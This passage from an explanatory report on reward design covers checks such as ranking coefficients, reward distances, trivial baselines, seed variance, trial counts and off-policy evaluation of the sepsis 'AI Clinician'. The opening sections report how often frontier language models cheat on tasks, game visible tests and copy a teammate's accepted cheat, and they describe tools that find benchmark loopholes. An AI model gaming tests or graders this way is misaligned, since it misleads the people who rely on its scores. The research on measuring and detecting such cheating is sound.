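| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences mean less, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells evaluations to AI developers.

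The news reports compare companies rather than showing whether models have improved. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark is some evidence of improvement. The gap between o3's 11.8% in Thaman's tests and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't show improvement, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Very low rates also aren't new, since Claude Opus 4.5 had no flagged runs on Thaman's standard tasks, yet the later Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's.

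Other tests from 2026 gave higher figures for OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five of these models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to get around the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These tasks are harder than ordinary office work, and the rates include failed attempts.

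The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that results for OpenAI and Anthropic models changed considerably with the prompt. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated.

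The newest OpenAI models, at least, probably rarely cheat on ordinary tasks with ordinary instructions. That is useful to know when choosing a model for such work, but it is weak evidence of how the models behave when a task is very hard or impossible, or when the instructions seem to invite cheating. A low rate of cheating also doesn't make a faulty grader safe to train on, because a shortcut that starts in 2% of attempts can spread quickly when honest attempts usually fail.

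### Who can write a task that holds

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Designing these tasks carefully takes two kinds of knowledge, and often no one person has both.

One is knowledge of how software can leak or break. The weaknesses that Thaman fixed, such as answers stored beside the input files, had little to do with the subject of the tasks, so the same few measures worked for all four kinds of task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring types of flaw from past incidents and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers. They also built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search a benchmark for loopholes. A developer with no knowledge of log analysis or medicine could use tools like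 these.

The other kind is knowledge of the subject, such as the rule about centuries, which no checklist can supply. Someone has to know which cases are rare but important, which discounts a sales agent may offer, or whether a plausible medical answer would harm the patient. They also have to be right, because a wrong test penalises correct work.

Checking for cheating afterwards depends on the same knowledge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting cheating on programming problems in clear-cut cases, and that hidden tests added little. Unclear cases need an expert. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when a model uses one. This reliably measures a model's inclination to cheat, but it can't show whether a task contains loopholes that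 nobody planted.

A language model trains on a great many tasks, each with its own tests or criteria, so getting its rewards right takes much more work than getting the single formula for a driving reward right. If a specialist needs an hour to check each task, 10,000 tasks take about five working years. Developers can save time by having language models write and check the tasks, but a model that gets the leap-year rule for centuries wrong may write both the faulty program and a test that accepts it.

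## Checking that a learned policy does the task

Every check on a learned policy can miss errors. A test, for example, can pass an incorrect program if the test itself is wrong. Different checks miss different errors, so a designer catches more by combining them, starting with those that need no training.

| Check | Can detect | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward's ranking of runs with people's | Wrong weights, missing outcomes | Behaviour that no ranked run contains | An expert's time |
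| Measure the distance to a trusted reward | Differences that matter only in other environments | Errors in the trusted reward | Having a trusted reward |
| Measure success separately from the return | High return without success | Whatever the measure leaves out | Defining the measure |
| Watch runs | Strange behaviour nobody thought to measure | Rare failures, forces, anything off camera | Hours of attention |
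| Try trivial policies | Tests that need no skill | Loopholes that take skill to use | Very little |
| Retrain with other seeds and algorithms | Lucky or fragile results | Faults that affect every training run | Many times the training cost |
| Change the physics and sensors | Reliance on details of the simulator | Faults that every version shares | Extra runs, sometimes a robot |
| Test in unseen environments | Memorised routes, wrong goals | Situations nobody built | Building the environments |

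### Comparing rankings before training

A designer can rank runs by their return under the reward function and have people rank the same runs. If the rankings differ, the designer knows that the reward is wrong before training anything. Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows of for finding such faults. One of the eight checks on driving rewards does this on a small scale by comparing a crash with a parked car.

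Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a form of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

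Take Knox's driving example again, with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for parking, −50 for crashing and an average of 4 for a risky policy that crashes on one trip in ten. Most people would rank arriving first, then parking, then the risky policy, then crashing. The reward puts the risky policy above parking, so five of the six pairs agree and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A larger crash penalty raises it:

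| Return for a crash | Expected return, risky policy | Risky policy against parking | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | Ranked above | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | Tied | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | Ranked below | 1 |

With a crash reward of −100, the coefficient is perfect, yet the reward still favours driving for a car that crashes on 9% of its trips, because 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1. The coefficient can't reflect this problem because nobody ranked such a car. It also counts every reversed pair equally, regardless of how much people care about that pair.

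The ranked runs should therefore differ widely. Muslimani and colleagues took their runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues used, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

### Two studies with 11 practitioners each

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the better one 65% of the time when shown only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when also shown each reward's coefficient. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of performance, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that a correct ranking helps, but not how often a real expert's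 ranking would be correct.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. All the practitioners could see the returns that their weights gave to the runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and counted how often the agents touched down on the pad in 125 test runs per reward.

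The success rate averaged 63% for the six people who had the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). The groups were so small that a second person with a working reward in the group of five would have doubled its average. That group's reported standard error of 20 percentage points is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The coefficient also reduced the work only slightly, since participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

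### The distance between two reward functions

A designer who already trusts one reward can compare another with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It ignores differences that can't change the best policy, namely rescaling and potential-based shaping. The first step replaces each reward $R$ with

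$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Any potential-based shaping in $R$ cancels out. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. In one small grid, two rewards are 0.27 apart even though they have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the ground is slippery and moves can fail, the best policy under one of them accepts a penalty to stay away from a cliff.

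A small distance also limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$K$ is at least 1 and grows if the sample underrepresents steps that these policies take. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, $K$ = 1 and rewards of 1 or −1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200. A distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 16, but a distance of 0.27 gives a limit of 432, which is more than the largest possible loss.

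The choice of sample matters, as Gleave and colleagues showed using a maze where the agent must get around a wall. They trained new agents on several rewards, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the agents' true returns, where higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random exploration | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture of both | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
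|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage is a reward function designed to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Experts have no reason to go there, so the two functions look identical on a sample of expert runs. The agent trained alongside the reward learned from demonstrations scored −5.4, so anyone who judged that reward by watching the agent would have approved it.

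EPIC is mainly useful for benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, since several methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. That won't help if all the methods learned from the same mistaken judges. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. A large distance also doesn't prove that a reward is bad. In the 2026 comparison of automatic reward searches, distance from an expert's reward did not predict success.

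### Return and success together

After training, the designer needs a measure of success that was not the training reward, such as the number of landings on the pad. Reporting it alongside the return helps locate the fault. If the return is high and the task fails, there is probably a loophole. If both are low, the agent may just have learned badly. If the task succeeds with a low return, the reward is too low for good behaviour, and better training may make the agent worse at the task.

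Many papers don't report both a policy's return and its performance on the task. Of the eight driving papers with reward shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported the return. Most of the eight compared policies by other measures. Without the return, readers can't tell whether frequent crashes came from the reward or from poor optimisation.

### What video leaves out

Watching runs is the easiest way to notice something nobody thought to measure, such as a boat circling in a lagoon. But a camera angle can hide whether a robot hand is holding an object, and no video shows how hard a robot presses on a patient. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a policy fails on one run in 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 recordings contain no failure.

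Video of a trained agent doesn't show what it would do if circumstances changed. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, so recordings of it reveal no problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

When a recording does show something odd, the designer can compare the recorded run's return with that of a minimally corrected run, a test that Knox and colleagues suggest for finding loopholes. By this test, the reward is at fault when the car stops on the highway ramp, and the training is at fault when the agent falls into Jueng's +5 pit. The test is most useful for loopholes that limit performance without ruining it. For example, a racing car that stays too close to the middle of the track still finishes,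 so the loophole doesn't show up in its success rate. The designer must be able to estimate the corrected run's return, which is harder when other drivers would have reacted differently.

### Policies that need no skill

A high score is weak evidence that a policy has learned a task if a trivial policy scores as well. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved the joints of five simulated robots in a fixed rhythm, without using any sensor data. Each joint followed a sine wave, with separate speeds for the two halves of the cycle, and a search chose about a dozen parameters per robot. These robots did about as well overall as robots trained with PPO, which typically adjusts thousands of parameters, though a stronger algorithm called SAC beat them on most tasks. A good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a policy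 can react to what the robot senses. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did no training at all and found that small networks with randomly guessed weights often performed well on classic control tasks.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge had the same weakness. *SMACv2* (2022) describes agents that could see only the time step and their own identification number, so they could learn only a schedule of actions. There were only four maps on which they could not learn a good policy at all. A recording of their battles might show well-timed attacks even though the agents couldn't see the enemy.

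Doing nothing is an even simpler baseline. τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents, partly by checking whether the database ends up in the right state. The agent should refuse some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and a refusal leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure at 5 tasks out of 115, or about 4%. An airline agent that scores 50% is therefore only 12 points above the do-nothing baseline.

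### Training again

A number called the random seed controls the chance involved in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot that differed only in their seed. The average results of two groups of five runs differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if the groups came from different algorithms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparing averages of five runs on a common set of Atari tests gives a false positive more than half the time. *Position* (2024) finds that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment.

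Someone who will use one finished policy can test that policy directly. Training with several seeds matters for claims about a reward or a training method, or if someone will retrain the policy later. *What Broke & Why* similarly accepts one seed for measuring a finished system over many prompts, but not for claims about training gains or stability.

An average can also hide failures. Suppose 90 of 100 trained agents always succeed and ten always fail. The mean success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%, but no agent has a success rate near 90%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends plotting individual runs and reporting how much the agents vary.

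Training with a different algorithm tests whether a reward works only with the method the designer tuned it for. A better optimiser may also find a loophole that the first one missed, so that the return rises while success at the task falls, as happened with larger networks on the highway ramp.

Designers can also retrain with a meaningless reward to see how much of an improvement depends on the reward. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which random rewards raised the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Memorisation may partly explain the gain, because the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text. The review treats the cause as an open question, since other studies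 point to the training method or the model's strength. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised, and found steady improvement only with correct rewards.

### New physics and new surroundings

Raffin and colleagues also disturbed their simulated robots after training by adding noise to one sensor, making it fail, and pushing the robots at random. SAC's performance fell quickly when the sensor became unreliable. When the researchers trained SAC with noise on the sensor, it learned to do without that sensor, so the original policy had depended on a reading it didn't need. The rhythmic robots had no sensors, so sensor faults couldn't affect them, but pushes did.

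They then transferred policies for a four-legged robot from the simulator to the real machine, without randomising the physics in training.

| Policy | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Fixed rhythm | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The simulator left out how the motors behave, and soft actor-critic (SAC) had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that did little on the real robot and could damage its motors. Choosing the policy that was fastest in simulation would have meant choosing the one that barely moved on the real robot. Perturbing the simulation before running a policy on the robot is cheaper and avoids risking the hardware, but it reveals the problem only if someone thinks to perturb the part of the simulator that is wrong.

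Running a policy in new environments tests whether it learned the task or only one solution to it. *SMACv2* randomises the teams and starting positions in StarCraft, which makes agents that see only the time step fail on every map. Agents with full observations that had done well on all the original maps won only about half their battles against equal teams. In the maze experiment, policies trained in the original maze ran straight into the wall after the researchers moved it, even if the reward was right. A policy can therefore fail in a new environment because it needs retraining, not because the reward is wrong. Retraining it there with the same reward shows whether the policy or the reward was at fault.

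### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A designer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

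| Trials | Upper limit, no failures | Upper limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim rises to about 4,740. By the same reasoning, a car would have to drive about 3 million km without a crash to show that it crashes less than once per million km.

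*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies such limits to learned policies, separates the choice of confidence level from the choice of acceptable failure rate. The confidence level, here 95%, concerns uncertainty from limited testing. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does, and statistical methods can't determine it.

Comparing two policies also takes a lot of testing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. The survey also warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator, which makes them less informative than independent trials. A designer may learn little more from ten runs at each of 300 starting positions than from one run at each. More importantly, test results apply only to conditions like those tested. If no test included a stop sign, 3,000 trials without a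 failure don't show how the policy handles stop signs. Some policies, such as those for treating patients, can't be tested in thousands of trials, so researchers try to judge them from past records.

### When the check becomes the target

A validation measure stops being independent once designers use it to choose rewards or policies. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies on 20 trials each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 15%. There is about a 55% chance that at least one policy passes all its trials. If the designer reports only that policy, the 95% confidence bound puts its failure rate below 13.9%, although the true rate is still 15%. A fresh set of trials would probably reveal the mistake.

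The same applies to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A designer who adjusts the weights 44 times to raise it may end up with a reward that fits the ranked runs but misranks others. The 2026 paper also introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a network can maximise to learn a reward. Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual method on three simulated tasks. But a high coefficient on the comparisons used in training is then no evidence that the reward is right, so the designer has to hold some comparisons out for testing.

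Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which would optimise the chosen reward more strongly than any earlier test did. They accept revising a reward after watching an agent if its behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is. For example, a designer who sees a car brake violently and realises that comfort matters should add comfort to both the measure of success and the reward.

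### Recording the choices

Revisions like these are easy to lose track of. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that designers keep updating while a system is in use. It has six sections, covering basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. Several of the entries deal directly with loopholes. For the highway merge, they might read:

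| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance metric, which the reward includes | Average speed of all cars |
| Oversight metric, which the reward leaves out | Longest wait on the ramp |
| Known failure mode | A car parks on the ramp so that others keep their speed |
| Update trigger | Any car waits more than a minute |
| Changelog | Reward changed from average speed to average journey time, and why |

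Gilbert and colleagues wrote a full report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve through user feedback. Its questions include which outputs would lead the designers to take the chatbot offline and who can veto its operation. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), recommends making such reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical areas, so that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups can examine what a system optimises. Both works rely on examples and do not test whether the reports prevent failures. A report can't list a loophole that nobody has found, but outsiders can use it to see which checks the designers made.

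Research papers often omit information needed to check that a learned policy does the task. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers and found that nine left part of the task undescribed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper in one well-known review of deep reinforcement learning used five or fewer seeds, and that some papers averaged only their best runs. *Physical AI* cites similar gaps in robot learning papers, which inadequately report the number of trials, the starting conditions and what counted as success. These three sources cover only some of the checks, and the first two are several years old.

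## Judging a policy that cannot be tried out: treatment of sepsis

Most of the checks so far involve running the policy. For some conditions, such as diabetes, the policy can be run on a simulated patient, as in the blood-glucose experiments. For many others no simulator is good enough, and nobody can let a program experiment on critically ill people. But hospitals have records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients. Research on sepsis shows how much can be learned from such records about a policy that no doctor has followed.

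In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. While treating the infection, doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. The traditional target is an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. But *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that a single target doesn't suit every patient and that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

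### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented a system for choosing these doses, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on records of 17,083 stays in intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 US hospitals. They set up the task as follows:

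- **States.** The records give 48 facts about a patient for each four-hour step, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, over up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups, and each group is a state.
- **Actions.** There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. The lowest level is no treatment, and each of the others covers a quarter of the doses that doctors actually gave.
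- **Reward.** The agent gets +100 at the end if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with γ = 0.99.

The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They repeated this for 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on Boston records held back from training.

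The policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on the other hospitals' records, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough way to convert such values into mortality $m$, for a stay of $T$ steps:

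$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\big(100(1-m) - 100\,m\big)$$

For a stay of 14 steps, about the average in the Boston records, the expected value is 86.9 × (1 − 2m), where m is mortality. The doctors' value of 56.9 therefore implies a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in hospital. The policy's value of 84.5 implies a mortality between 1% and 2%. To achieve that, better doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths, which is hard to believe and suggests that the estimate is too favourable.

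### What the reward should count

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) objects to rewarding the agent only at the end, for survival. Doctors give these drugs to correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours, and an agent rewarded only at the end may never learn that connection. The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), cites trials in which better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not lead to better survival, and sometimes went with worse survival. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) likewise warns that an agent rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressor.

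The reply is convincing about the reward, since survival is an outcome and blood pressure is mostly a means to it. But using a survival reward still requires medical knowledge. When doctors judge that a patient can't be saved, they may stop vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterwards. Komorowski's team removed such cases because the doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive, but a programmer who didn't know about this practice would have left them in.

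Other designers reward signs of recovery along the way. One such sign is a fall in the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. Another is a fall in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A simple version is

$$r_t = a\,(\text{SOFA}_t - \text{SOFA}_{t+1}) + b\,(\text{lactate}_t - \text{lactate}_{t+1})$$

Without discounting, the agent can't gain reward by making a score rise and fall, just as with potential-based shaping. Unlike such shaping, this reward counts the final values as outcomes. If $a$ = 5 and the designer keeps the ±100 for survival, a final SOFA score four points lower is worth 20, the same as a 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival. Only someone who knows what such a score means for a patient's later life can judge whether that is reasonable.

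| Reward | What the designer assumes | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treatment in the first days affects who is alive later | All survivors count the same, even those with lasting organ damage |
| Blood pressure on target | The right target is known | Too much vasopressor |
| Falling SOFA score | A lower score means a healthier patient | Part of the score depends on the treatment |
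| Falling lactate | Lactate tracks how well blood reaches the organs | Some patients need vasopressors although their lactate is normal |

The original SOFA score adds one point for low blood pressure without drugs, but three or four for any dose of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor. An agent could therefore improve the score by leaving low blood pressure untreated.

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to build a reward from the main factors in mortality and the indicators in treatment guidelines, but someone still has to choose those factors and indicators.

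### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates what one policy would achieve from runs that another policy produced. The usual method gives each patient a weight that compares how likely the new policy π and the doctors' policy π<sub>D</sub> were to choose the treatments the patient received:

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

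$G_i$ is the patient's return. A simpler version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average, but when Gottesman and colleagues tried such unweighted methods on sepsis records, the estimates fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate in range but introduces some bias.

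Suppose a dataset records ten decisions for each of 10,000 patients, and at every decision the doctor had a 50% chance of doing what the new policy advises. The chance of agreement on all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten patients received exactly the advised treatment. If the policy never acts at random, each of them has a weight of 1,024 and everyone else has a weight of 0. If one of the ten died, the estimated mortality is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

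The effective sample size expresses this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With ten equal weights it is 10. If one of the ten patients had a weight ten times as large as each of the others, it would be 19²/109, or 3.3. The number of matching patients also depends heavily on the length of the stay:

| Agreement at each decision | Full matches in 10,000 patients, 10 decisions | 18 decisions (72 hours) |
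|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 282 | 16 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,501 |

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own policy on the Boston records, with the same 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because short stays are easier to match. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched just 167 patients.

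For the evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy by giving the advised action a probability of 99% and splitting the remaining 1% equally among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient's weight above zero. But if doctors were equally likely to choose the advised action or a particular alternative, choosing the alternative even once still makes a patient's weight almost 2,400 times smaller, so the softening adds little information.

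Komorowski and colleagues point out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Checking this is a sensible safeguard against treatments that nobody has tried, but it doesn't make the whole policy testable, because the records would almost never contain a run of ten choices that each occur 5% of the time.

Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep policies close to what doctors already do. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh blended a learned policy with the doctors' own. Such policies are easier to evaluate, though they can't depart far from current practice.

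### Giving no treatment looks best

In the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' decisions in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues found the same with one of their estimators. They explained that only patients who received neither treatment match such a policy, and doctors withhold both when patients aren't very ill.

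Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that it affects theirs. They argue that if the bias were strong, the AI Clinician would have recommended no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that their policy is not simply a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched it were as ill as the rest. They could have checked this by comparing the patients with large weights against everyone else.

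Jeter and colleagues also argue that the policy can keep deaths from lowering its score by disagreeing with the doctors in hard cases, because those patients then hardly count. Komorowski and colleagues answer that disagreement removes a patient from the estimate whether the policy or the doctors were right. That answer would be enough with plenty of data and complete records. But when few patients were treated as a policy recommends, some policies will happen to disagree mostly about patients who died, and choosing the best of 500 scores favours those policies. The test at other hospitals guards against such luck, but not against a bias in both sets of records.

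The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses. They got the same U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality at zero difference, for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses in the records, so a big difference usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, and doctors give large doses to the sickest patients. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their version of the plot, which averages the differences over a stay. A patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less therefore counts as a perfect match.

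### What the records leave out

Importance weighting assumes that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug cuts mortality from 50% to 40% in 1,000 severe cases and from 5% to 4% in 1,000 mild ones. Doctors can tell the two apart at the bedside, but the records don't include severity. They give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

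| Policy | Mortality estimated from the records | True mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| The doctors' choices | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Treat everybody | 36.4% | 22.0% |

The drug helps every kind of patient, yet the records make withholding it look like the best policy. Records from more patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the records did include severity, a designer could compare patients who were equally sick, but no statistical test can confirm that nothing else is missing. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that clinicians have to judge whether anything is missing from what they know about the disease.

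Researchers can also lose information when they simplify the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The policies from the later runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. These policies can't all be right, and the records give little basis for choosing between them.

The available actions also affect how an agent behaves. When the only treatment an agent could choose was a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and had no other way to provide it. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

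### Four hours in one step

Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's condition can change a lot within a four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient who receives a vasopressor after their blood pressure collapses and then recovers, all in one step. The average blood pressure for that step may look normal, so an agent could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure.

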